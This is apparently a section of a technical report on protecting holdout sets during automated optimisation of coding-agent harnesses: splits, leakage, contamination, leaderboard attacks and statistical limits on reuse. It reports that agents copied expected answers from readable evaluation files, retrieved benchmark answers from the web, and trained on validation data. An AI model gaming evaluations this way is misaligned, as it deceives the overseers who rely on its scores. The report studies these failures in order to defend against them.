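Whether a result carries over also depends on how different the new tasks are. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an optimiser revised a harness over four rounds using three system-optimisation tasks. The gain was largest on those three tasks and smaller on other system-optimisation tasks, with no clear gain on unrelated families. A holdout would have supported the new harness only if it came from the same family. Either result would be correct, so the developer has to decide whether to test for improvement within that family or beyond it.

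If the assistant will only maintain one company's repositories, later bug reports from those repositories make a suitable holdout. A claim about unfamiliar projects requires whole repositories that the search never used. A single holdout can serve both purposes if it contains both kinds of task and the developer reports a separate score for each. In a second dataset from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, one web framework accounts for nearly half of the tasks. Assigning them all to training or all to the holdout would have left the split badly unbalanced, so the dataset divides them between the two. Of the 109 held-out code-generation tasks, 47 come from this framework and 62 from repositories that the model never trained on.

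Splitting by date best matches real use, where the system will face tasks that do not exist yet. Wang and colleagues tested first on a March 2026 holdout, which was newer than the search tasks, and then on the July release. Only 20 of the 107 July tasks were in Python, the language of all the search tasks. Their best harness solved 42.3% of the March tasks and 37.7% of the July tasks, compared with 39.2% and 29.3% for the strongest competing methods. This is good evidence that its advantage was not confined to Python. The drop in its score is harder to interpret because the tasks differed in both date and language.

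A single later period can also be unusual. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, concordance for deletions ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cut-off dates, depending on which projects were removing code at the time.

The relevant date is when the bug was reported or fixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a repository may be years older than the issue used as a task. It adds that a model provider may have had private access to material before publication, and that later models can train on recent tasks once someone releases them. A date split is therefore free of contamination only for particular models.

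Splitting a single benchmark cannot remove features that all its tasks share. *Bad Genius* (2026) gives file names, directory layout and feedback format as examples. If an optimiser writes a harness that depends on the benchmark's directory layout, the harness will score better on both the search set and the holdout, but lose that advantage outside the benchmark. Detecting this dependence requires tasks in a different format.

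### How information about the holdout escapes

The simplest way for a holdout to leak is through a file the agent can read. Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that agents reviewing contracts had access to a directory of earlier evaluation results. They opened the files and copied the expected answer for the current case. They scored 100% on a suite of 47 cases, but only 68.1% after Wahi deleted the files and removed their file tools. On five other suites, scores fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

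The holdout should be on another machine or under another user account, with a separate program to run the final test. Logs, caches and backups need the same protection. Telling the optimiser not to look at the holdout would be a weak defence, because any code it writes can open whatever its user account can open.

Holdout text can also enter the harness as a worked example. Optimisers often add examples to prompts, and a developer who collects the examples from the whole task pool will include some from the holdout. In Wahi's system, a language model rejects any edit that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a training case, or that contains an identifier found in only one case. A developer could use a program outside the loop to run a similar search for holdout text in the final harness, though the search would miss paraphrases.

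Critiques can reveal a task without quoting it. If a language model reads a failed attempt on a holdout task and reports that the assistant "forgets to reject usernames with a trailing newline", the optimiser can correct that failure without seeing the task. The component that diagnoses failures should therefore receive transcripts only from the search set, and any memory or notes that the optimiser keeps between rounds should draw only on that set.

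Even a single total score leaks information about the holdout if it affects a decision. When a developer stops the run because the holdout score has peaked, or submits the round with the highest holdout score, the holdout becomes a second validation set. *MemoHarness* (2026) avoided this by choosing its final harness on validation results, so it reported some final scores below the peak reached during the search. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, one intermediate round had reached 100%. The damage grows the more often a developer checks the holdout total to make such decisions.

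Human developers can leak information from the holdout too. Someone who reads the holdout failures will find it hard to ignore them when rewriting the optimiser's instructions for the next run. Even without reading them, a developer who sees a disappointing final score, changes the method and tries again on the same holdout is using that holdout to select a method. Having a colleague run the final test and log every use of the holdout makes this harder to do by accident.

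### Answers on the web and in training data

Hiding files does not help if the answers are public. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, examined search agents that do well on benchmarks such as BrowseComp, whose questions require long web searches. They flagged requests for pages associated with a benchmark, then had a language model check whether the returned content closely matched the original question. They counted an attempt as a leak only when both checks agreed.

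The proportion of leaked attempts ranged from 2.1% to 11.2% across five agents, and was highest for Agents-A1. When Pang and colleagues blocked dataset sites, code repositories and searches containing benchmark names, Agents-A1's accuracy on its leaked attempts fell from 91.6% to 46.5%, and its overall accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.3%. The other four agents' overall accuracy fell by between 0.1 and 2.7 points. Blocking whole sites may also remove legitimate sources, so some of the lost points may not reflect copied answers. This kind of filter will also miss copies on sites that nobody has listed.

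The risk is greater in an optimisation loop than in a single evaluation. The fix for a bug on GitHub is usually public, and an optimiser could add a tool that searches for it. That edit would raise the holdout score as much as the search score. The scoring environment should therefore have no web access, or only a stored copy of the pages the tasks need.

Models may also have seen the tasks during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports evidence of this from an audit of the benchmark, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit memorised details. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change for one task from a short snippet of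 its description. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both a task's description and its fix from the task's identifier alone.

This establishes exposure, but not how much it raised the benchmark scores. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes while asking the questions, which could have contaminated the answers, though OpenAI had a second model check the strong examples for this. OpenAI also describes a task whose hidden tests required a parameter that the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter in its reasoning, from the software's history. It could have learned this from ordinary documentation, and such knowledge would help with real work on the same project.

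OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its checks found less contamination. *Separating signal from noise*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. A benchmark therefore needs separate checks for contamination and for faulty tests.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) instead removed familiar cues from the repositories. Every model tested did worse and needed more interaction, mainly because it had trouble navigating the code. Memorisation is a plausible reason, but unfamiliar code can be harder to navigate even for a model that has memorised nothing.

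Training exposure distorts a comparison of two harnesses less than an absolute score, because both harnesses use the same model and both benefit. It can still distort the comparison, because tasks that the model solves from memory leave no room for improvement, and a harness that prompts the model to recall old fixes will gain only on exposed tasks. The optimiser is usually also a language model, and it may remember holdout tasks from its training even if nobody has shown them to it during optimisation. Ideally, the holdout tasks should be newer than the training data of both models.

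Recall and general knowledge are also hard to separate. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp's questions without searching, while a group of smaller open-weight models averaged 1.5%. They attribute this to the growing breadth of models' knowledge.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

Organisations that run public benchmarks cannot hide every task, because outsiders need something to practise on. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, therefore keeps several sets of tasks with different access rules. Its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark consists of puzzles in which the test taker works out a rule and produces a grid of coloured cells.

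| Set | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | Everyone | Learning the format and training models |
| Public evaluation | Everyone | Testing during development |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and providers' servers during a test | Scoring commercial models; standings during the 2025 contest |
| Private | A few trusted people | Deciding the winners of the contest |

Testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to a company's servers. ARC Prize requires these companies not to retain the data, but accepts that some of it may leak over time, hence the term "semi-private". It leaves web search off because a search could put the text of a puzzle on the web. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. The private set is less exposed because the contest uses it to test self-contained systems, which send nothing to an outside provider.

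The 2025 contest used the semi-private set much as an optimisation loop uses a validation set. Entrants could see their standing on it throughout the contest and adjust their systems. The private set then decided the winners. ARC Prize required entrants to share their solutions before they saw the final score, so nobody could revise a solution in response to the result.

Comparing scores on two sets can reveal overfitting. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists early results for the first version of the benchmark. The program icecuber, which won the 2020 contest, scored 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private set. Claude 3.5 scored 21% and 14%, while a system by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. ARC Prize now says that the public tasks in that version were easier and accepts a difference of up to 10 points. Claude 3.5's 7-point gap is therefore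 weak evidence of overfitting, but icecuber's 22-point gap is more than twice the accepted difference.

For ARC-AGI-2, the accepted difference between scores on the sets is only 3 points, because ARC Prize calibrated the sets to similar difficulty. A score of 50% on a hundred tasks has a standard error of 5 points, so on sets of about that size, the scores of a system that never overfitted could easily differ by more than 3 points by chance.

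ARC Prize also tracks whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows over time, since this could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also has to narrow as both scores approach 100%, so this check is useful only while scores are well below that.

Private developers face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the assistant runs on a hosted model, every test on the holdout sends the tasks to the provider, so the holdout is only semi-private unless the contract forbids the provider from keeping them. ARC Prize also warns model providers in its policy not to expect repeated rounds of optimisation based on its feedback. A team that shares one holdout among several projects could adopt the same rule.

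### Wahi's frozen holdouts

Wahi's system, which optimises prompts for reviewing contracts and code, shows how these rules work in production. A coordinating agent runs the evaluations and applies the edits. Three other language-model components diagnose failures, write edits and review them, but they have no tools and receive only training cases.

The coordinator first runs the original prompt on the whole suite. It then splits the tasks once into a training set and a holdout, stratified so that both have the same ratio of passes to failures, and keeps that split fixed. After each round, the only holdout result it reads is the overall pass rate. An edit stays if the training pass rate has not fallen, and the loop stops after three rounds without an improvement in that rate.

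The separation of roles is the best part of the design, because the component that writes the edits cannot open the holdout. But the system has no validation set. The optimiser reads the training cases and the loop uses the same cases to decide which edits to accept, so the training gain is subject to both overfitting and selection bias. The holdout score is also available after every round, so the holdout is not fully protected in the sense used here, even though no automatic rule uses the score.

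In the largest suite, with 81 training cases and 19 held out, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the holdout. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence and treats them as the only result in the paper that supports a claim of generalisation.

The result is less impressive when counted in cases. A gain of 11.1 points on 81 cases is nine cases, and 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two. Each holdout case is worth 5.3 points, so 10.5 was the closest possible value to 11.1, and one case more or fewer would have given 15.8 or 5.3. If the new prompt fixed two cases and broke none, the 95% confidence interval for the share of new cases it would fix runs from about 1% to 33%. When Wahi reran an unchanged suite, the result typically changed by no more than one case, so the improvement on these 19 cases may well be real, but how far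 it extends to other contracts is still very uncertain.

The written protocol does not fit this result either. It sets the holdout at 20% of a suite's cases, with a minimum of four and a maximum of eight, but the largest suite has 19 holdout cases and the paper does not explain why. The protocol also skips the holdout for suites with fewer than 20 cases, and seven of the ten suites are that small.

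Each case in a holdout of four to eight is worth 12 to 25 points, and Wahi acknowledges that such a score can reveal little beyond gross failure. A holdout this small can also cause false alarms, because the system warns of overfitting when the training score rises but the holdout score does not. Suppose an edit fixes 5% of new cases and breaks none. The chance that it fixes none of eight holdout cases is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about two in three such edits would trigger the warning if they also raised the training score.

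### When there are too few tasks

Overfitting is easiest on small suites, which also have the fewest tasks to spare for a holdout. Wahi tuned a code-quality judge on 15 directories until it agreed exactly with the reference scores on 80% of them. On the full suite of 54, agreement was 51.9%. Assuming the 15 gave the same results again, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting is the likely explanation, but human engineers scored 15 of the directories and a calibrated model scored the rest, so the difference in labels may have contributed.

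Writing new tasks is the best remedy. A company that reviews contracts, for example, can set aside next month's contracts as a holdout while the search runs on the existing cases. Whoever prepares the new tasks should not know what the optimiser has changed, and should write down the correct answers before anyone runs the new prompt. The company also has to run the seed on the new tasks, because they may be harder than the old ones. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) introduced a second batch of tasks in this way and found that gains from GEPA, a prompt optimiser, did not carry over to it.

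If new tasks are unavailable, the developer can rotate the holdout. With 40 cases, the developer divides them into five groups, or folds, of eight, runs a complete search on four of the folds, and scores the winning prompt on the fifth. The developer repeats this until each fold has served once as the holdout. Every case then has a result from a prompt whose search never used it.

Each search must start again from the seed, with no notes or examples from the earlier ones. If the developer ran one search on all 40 cases and then divided them into folds to test the winner, the test would be useless, because the winner would already have been tuned on every fold. Rotation measures the search procedure rather than any particular prompt. The developer would normally run a sixth search on all 40 cases to produce the prompt for use, and use the pooled result from the first five to estimate its performance.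 Those five results are not independent, since any two searches share 24 of their 32 cases.

Evaluation takes most of the compute. In Wahi's run with 100 cases, running the suite used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures and writing and reviewing the edits used about 15,000. Five searches on four-fifths of the cases take roughly four times as much evaluation as one search on all of them. This may be practical for a suite of 40 short cases, but it often is not for coding tasks that take an hour each.

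The remaining option is not to claim that the improvement generalises. A developer with 18 cases can say that the new prompt passes 15 of them where the old one passed 11, and that nobody has tested it on others. That may be enough if the 18 cases are the actual work, such as a fixed set of reports that the system produces every month. For small suites, Wahi relies on mechanical checks and a language-model review of whether each edit's rule would hold for an unseen case. Such a review can reject an edit that names a particular company, but it does not estimate how well the prompt will do on new contracts.

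## How often a holdout can be consulted

Developers who have one set of hidden tasks usually consult it more than once. Even if the optimiser never sees the tasks, a long series of scores can reveal a lot about them. This report calls a set whose scores steer the run a validation set, though statisticians and competition organisers usually call it a holdout.

Adaptive data analysis means choosing what to test next based on earlier results from the same data. Its formal theory dates from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

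### Learning the answers from the scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that takes no skill at the task. Suppose a competition has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions and reports the score of every submission. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

1. Submit 100 lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

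Random lists score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. About half of them score above 50%, and those average about 51.3%. If the entrant keeps fifty of these and takes a majority vote on each question, their small advantages add up, and the combined list scores about 57% on the hidden questions. It would score 50% on new ones, because the entrant has learned only which random answers happened to match.

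The best of the 100 random lists would score only about 54%. With 1,000 lists, the best would score about 55%, but the majority vote would score about 71%. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack's advantage grows roughly as √(k/n) for k submissions and n questions, whereas the advantage of the best single list grows only as √((log k)/n). Rounding the scores stops the attack only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 3 percentage points here. At the time, Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places and relied mainly on limiting how often entrants could submit.

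The attack does not apply directly to coding assistants, because random patches can't pass tests. But a harness can choose between two ways of working on each task, and an optimiser can keep the choices that happened to coincide with higher scores. A loop that recombines old patches from an archive could do this without anyone intending an attack.

### Counting the possible histories

A worst-case calculation shows how much protection a hidden set still gives. For one candidate chosen without any knowledge of the n hidden tasks, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its measured success rate is off by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). With H such candidates, the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most H times as large. This step is called the union bound. Setting the total to 5% gives

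ε = √(ln(2H/0.05)/(2n)).

If a developer writes 100 candidates before scoring any of them on 1,000 tasks, H is 100 and ε is 6.4 points. With 95% confidence, all 100 scores are within 6.4 points of the true success rates.

When the optimiser adapts, the second candidate depends on the first result and therefore on the hidden tasks. The formula still holds if H counts every candidate the optimiser might write. Suppose the evaluator answers only yes or no to whether a candidate beats the best so far. There is then one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates (one for each answer), four possible third candidates, and 2⁹⁹ possible hundredth candidates. If a seed fixes the optimiser's random choices in advance, each possible candidate is determined before anyone looks at the hidden tasks, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each, whichever path the run takes. Over 100 candidates,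 H is now 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 10³⁰, and ε is 19 points.

If at most five of the answers are yes, their positions determine the whole history. That leaves about 1.27 billion possible candidates and reduces ε to 11 points.

| What the optimiser learns about 100 candidates | Margin with 1,000 tasks | Margin with 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all are written | 6.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Yes or no, with at most five yeses | 11.1 points | 3.5 points |
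| Yes or no, without a limit | 19.1 points | 6.0 points |
| The exact score each time | 59 points | 21 points |

Releasing less information helps because it reduces the number of paths the search can take. A yes-or-no answer at most doubles the number of possible paths, while an exact score on 1,000 tasks can multiply it by 1,001, the number of possible scores. The margin depends on the logarithm of H, so it is only three times as wide for 10³⁰ possible candidates as for 100.

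These margins are worst-case limits that hold against any optimiser, including a malicious one, so actual gains can be much smaller. The majority vote, which uses 100 exact scores, gained 7 points where the bound allows 59. But the margins are wide for the small task sets common in work on agents. On a holdout of 108 tasks, like the one Wang and colleagues used for the coding assistant, the margin is about 20 points even for 100 candidates fixed in advance.

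Acceptance rules such as REUSE, from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), rely on the same counting. REUSE spreads its allowance for error over all possible histories of decisions.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when a submission clearly beats the record. Written for success rates, their algorithm works like this:

1. Choose a step size, such as 2 points. The first submission sets the record.
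2. Score each new submission on the hidden tasks.
3. If it beats the record by more than the step, round its score to the nearest multiple of the step and publish that as the new record.
4. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

An entrant who submits a random list now usually sees the old record and learns only that the list did not beat it. With a step of 2 points, the record can rise only about fifty times regardless of the number of submissions, so far fewer histories are possible than with exact scores.

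The Ladder guarantees that the published record stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far, however entrants choose their submissions. With k submissions and a holdout of n examples, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so k matters only through its logarithm. No method can do better than order √(log k/n), even when the submissions are fixed in advance. The guarantee is achievable because it does not cover the other submissions. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately estimate the performance of many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

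The formal guarantee is weak for small sets. For 1,000 tasks and 100 submissions, the count used in the proof gives a margin of about 33 points, even with the best choice of step. The Ladder also does not report real improvements smaller than the step, and a developer has to choose the step before knowing how large the improvements will be.

A second version of the algorithm sets the step automatically. It compares the new submission with the best one so far, task by task, and publishes a new score only if the lead exceeds one standard error of the difference. If two harnesses give different results on 10% of 1,000 tasks, the required lead is about 1 percentage point. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because its usual statistical interpretation assumes that the submission does not depend on the hidden data.

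They tried this version against their own attack, with 4,000 hidden labels. Ordinary scoring gave a strongly inflated result, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce among that many random lists. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on judging photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, so the Ladder did little harm there, but it could not have helped much either because the competition showed little overfitting.

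The protection weakens if one entrant has several accounts, each with its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the required number of hidden examples grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten parallel searches that share notes are equivalent to one entrant with ten accounts.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the feedback further, to one bit indicating whether a submission improved, and stop after a fixed number of improvements. With 5,000 hidden examples, 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, the first record holder's score is within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh's within 4.7, all with 95% confidence. These margins are narrower than those in the table partly because they cover only the record holders.

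### Thresholdout

The Ladder reports nothing about a candidate that fails to set a record. A developer may want to know something different, namely whether a high score on the search set is real. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this purpose. The developer sets a threshold and a budget, and the algorithm then handles each candidate as follows:

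1. Compute the candidate's score on the search set and on the holdout.
2. Add a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the search score.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with noise added, and subtract one from the budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is about 3 percentage points and a harness solves 70% of the search tasks. If it solves 69% of the holdout tasks, the developer sees 70% and learns only that the two scores are close. If it solves 60% of the holdout tasks, the developer sees a figure near 60% and uses one unit of the budget.

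The noise in the answers makes it hard to infer the result on any single task. The underlying theory is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect an output. Dwork and colleagues prove that a procedure with this property also limits overfitting, because a candidate can fit the holdout's peculiarities only if the answers reveal them.

The guarantee covers every answer given before the number of times candidates overfit the search set reaches the budget. The required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and roughly with the square root of the budget. A developer can therefore check a very large number of candidates if few of them overfit.

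The theorem as stated has constants too large for practical use. It requires about 7 million holdout tasks to keep 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence and a budget of five. Counting histories gives the same accuracy with about 1,200 tasks if the evaluator answers only yes or no, with at most five yeses. A developer could run Thresholdout with less noise and a smaller holdout, but would lose the formal guarantee.

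Thresholdout also suits harness optimisation poorly because its budget runs out quickly when search scores keep exceeding holdout scores by more than the threshold. This may happen in almost every round because the optimiser reads transcripts of the search tasks. If the search set is also easier than the holdout, the gap will exceed the threshold even for a candidate with no overfitting.

### Benchmarks that report several scores

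Many benchmarks report more than one number, such as accuracy on each of ten tasks, and users weight the numbers according to their needs. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) asked how many hidden examples a leaderboard needs if it must report the best score so far under any weighting a user requests.

The test-set size needed to support k submissions depends on the number of criteria. If that number is fixed, the required size grows with log k, as it does for a single score. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k. Allouah and Duchi call this change a phase transition. Between the two regimes, the required size rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. The theorem does not specify the constants, so developers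 can't use it to calculate how many tasks to collect.

The √k dependence arises because more submissions can set a record. Suppose one harness fails 10% of Python tasks and 90% of Java tasks, a second fails 40% of each, and a third fails 90% of Python tasks and 10% of Java tasks. The second beats the first when both languages count equally, and the third beats both when only Java counts. Each record makes the next one harder on a leaderboard with a single fixed weighting, but when many weightings are possible, every submission in a long series can be the best under some weighting, and each new record reveals information about the hidden tasks. Publishing only the name of the winner does not avoid the √k dependence.

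Allouah and Duchi's remedy, the Frontier Ladder, keeps a submission only if it improves on the earlier ones by a clear margin under at least one permitted weighting, and adds noise to what it releases. Allowing fewer weightings also helps. If users may only compare submissions on one criterion at a time, √k scaling arises only when the number of criteria is comparable to the number of submissions.

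A version of the majority-vote attack was tested on archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router that randomly assigned each question to one of two models. After thousands of submissions, the attacker combined the promising routers into a final one by majority vote. With the richer form of feedback, the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of any router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. With the other, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score.

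The table gives the share of 250 trials in which the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Task-by-task feedback | Overall records only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. The attacker used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than most developers would make, and chose them to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi establish a weakness but leave open how often it affects ordinary development.

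The rates for overall records are also high, but this interface published every record, however small the improvement, so they don't show that the Ladder failed. When Allouah and Duchi required a lead of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate for overall records fell from 56.0% to 8.4%, while the rate with task-by-task feedback was still 66.8%. Larger margins reduced that rate further but also began to hide real improvements.

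### Reused benchmarks that held up

If reuse were as harmful as the worst case allows, the most popular benchmarks in machine learning should be useless by now. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), using two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been tuning against for almost a decade. They built new test sets by following the original procedures, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and ran old and new models on them.

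Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The drop could come from overfitting to the old test set, from harder images in the new one, or from chance. Chance could explain only about 1 point on the new ImageNet set. To separate the other two explanations, Recht and colleagues compared the drop across models. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so overfitting should have made them lose more.

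Better models lost less accuracy than weaker ones on the new test images collected by Recht and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, moving from a standard residual network to the best model raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the old images, from 93.5% to 98.4%, and by 10.3 points on the new ones. On ImageNet, the gain from AlexNet to the top model was 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images, so harder images probably caused most of the drop. Harder images can also widen the accuracy gaps between good models, which could hide a little overfitting but not a large amount.

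The order of the models hardly changed overall, but it did change at the top. The model ranked first on the old ImageNet set came third on the new one, and the one ranked fourth came first. Their original scores differed by only 0.4 points, and an optimisation loop may accept or reject a candidate on a difference that small.

According to Bertran and colleagues, a 2019 meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final results in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that the final test sets were fresh and drawn from the same distribution as the public ones, so harder examples cannot explain a difference in results the way they can for ImageNet.

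Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect in a controlled experiment. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. For each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, they trained 30 models with random hyperparameters, then picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. They repeated this 30 times with new splits of the data, training 36,000 models in all.

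Picking settings by test score raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by about 1 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs accuracy did not rise, almost always because the same setting scored highest on both sets. The ranking of the eight designs stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of neighbouring designs swapped places on each of the other two. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on Recht and colleagues' new images, the settings picked by test score no longer had a clear advantage.

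They conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it. This depends on every design having had the same number of tries, so that each score rises by a similar amount. In an optimisation loop, the final candidate may have been selected from a hundred tries, while the seed had none. Only the candidate's score is then inflated, and the inflation looks like improvement.

### Why the overfitting was mild

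One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers unknowingly run the Ladder if they use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best. They ignore most small fluctuations in score, so few of these influence the next model.

Another reason a holdout can be reused is that successive models, like successive harnesses for one assistant, resemble each other, so chance affects their scores in much the same way. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* notes that similar models can still differ in accuracy, by as much as 15 points if they agree on 85% of examples. More accurate models also permit more reuse, because scores near 100% vary less by chance.

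Attacks that combine guesses are also weaker when a question has many possible answers, because a random guess is seldom right. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites this result to help explain why about 60% of the hyperparameter searches it studied showed no overtuning. In those searches, the true performance of the final setting was no worse than that of any setting that had held the best validation score earlier. Bertran and colleagues give a less reassuring summary of the same study, saying that overtuning was usually mild but that in some cases the chosen setting did worse than the default.

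Test-set size may be the simplest reason. Image benchmarks typically have 10,000 examples or more. With 10,000, the worst-case margin after 100 rounds of yes-or-no feedback is only 6 points.

### Agents that make hundreds of directed queries

Many people built the image models, and they often had other reasons for their design choices. Fregonara and colleagues chose settings by random search, which they describe as a weak test of adaptive overfitting. An optimising agent chooses each candidate in response to the last result and may do so several hundred times.

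Bertran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on such agents. They had Claude agents write and improve training code for eight problems, including image recognition, language modelling and predicting human preferences. The agents could submit models for scoring but could not open the validation data. Over runs of up to several hundred rounds, validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight problems. Agents given one-bit answers instead of numerical scores performed as well or slightly better on every problem.

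Their explanation is that successful strategies are short. A second agent compressed each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent then tried to reproduce the result using only this prompt and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5% of the original validation result or beat it. A prompt that short can name a model type and a few settings, but it has almost no room for details of particular validation examples.

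But when the agents could read the validation examples and had instructions to maximise validation accuracy at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result in 38 of 102 checkpoints. The agents often trained on the validation examples, and these gains disappeared when another agent tried to reproduce them from a short prompt. Bertran and colleagues had deliberately made overfitting easier, in several cases by using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels.

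This is only partly reassuring for harness optimisation. The validation sets in these experiments had at least 5,000 examples, whereas the coding assistant had 50 validation tasks. Other things being equal, chance errors are ten times as large with 50 tasks as with 5,000. A harness can also contain pages of instructions and code, which leaves room for facts about particular tasks, and nobody has yet shown that winning harnesses fit into 32 tokens. Hu and Tang's prompt experiments, in which reusing 16 selection items greatly inflated scores, are closer to the usual situation. Large sets do not remove the problem. Sun and colleagues used evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples, and under common acceptance rules up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements.

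The finding that image benchmarks show only mild overfitting probably carries over to an agent that sees only overall scores on thousands of tasks. It is a poor guide for an agent with fifty tasks, and it does not apply if the agent can read those tasks or remembers them from training. Every bound in this section assumes that the optimiser gets information about the hidden tasks only from the answers it receives.

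### Setting a limit

A developer should decide before the run how many candidates to score on the hidden tasks and what feedback the optimiser will get on each. The formula then gives the number of tasks required. For a margin of 5 points with 95% confidence, a single candidate requires about 740 tasks. A hundred candidates require about 1,700 if all are fixed in advance, 4,900 if the optimiser gets yes-or-no answers with at most five yeses, and 14,600 if the number of yeses is unlimited. Few agent developers have that many tasks. The rest can still use coarse feedback to reduce the risk, but should take the final estimate from a protected holdout scored once.

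The best default is to tell the optimiser only whether a candidate beats the record by a set margin. One standard error of the task-by-task difference is a reasonable minimum margin. On 50 validation tasks, a full list of passes and failures can carry 50 bits of information, a total score fewer than 6, and a yes or no at most one. The coding assistant's optimiser received the identifiers of the tasks that each edit fixed or broke, which is close to the full list. Those identifiers help an optimiser find regressions, but the search set can provide the same help without revealing validation results. Scores broken down by category should also come from the search set, since Allouah and Duchi's results suggest that reporting them from a hidden set makes that set unreliable sooner.

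The limit has to apply to the whole project, because parallel searches, restarted runs and team members testing changes by hand all use the same holdout tasks. An abandoned run counts towards the limit if anyone learned from its scores. A script that holds the tasks can enforce the limit by counting requests and rejecting any beyond it.

Reusing a whole hidden set is sometimes better than splitting it into small batches and using a fresh one each time. With 1,000 tasks and five candidates, five batches of 200 give a margin of error of 11.5 points. Scoring every candidate on all 1,000 tasks gives 6.0 points if the optimiser is told only yes or no for each. If it sees exact scores, the margin is 12.5 points, slightly worse than with batches.

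The developer should retire a hidden set when the planned number of queries is used up, when its tasks or answers have leaked, or when someone who works on the optimiser has read its failures. The developer can then move the tasks to the search set, where the transcripts become useful, and collect new tasks for the next run. Extending the query limit because the latest candidate looks promising would defeat the limit's purpose, since the decision would depend on the scores.

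## Comparing a candidate with its baseline on the same tasks

Hidden tasks are scarce, so a developer needs to learn as much as possible from each one. Pairing often halves the number of tasks needed to detect a given gain.

### The variance of a difference

Let A be the candidate's score on a randomly drawn task, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let B be the baseline's score on the same task. The gain is the average of A − B. Its precision depends on how much A − B varies from task to task. If a and b are the average scores, then

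Var(A − B) = E[((A − a) − (B − b))²] = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

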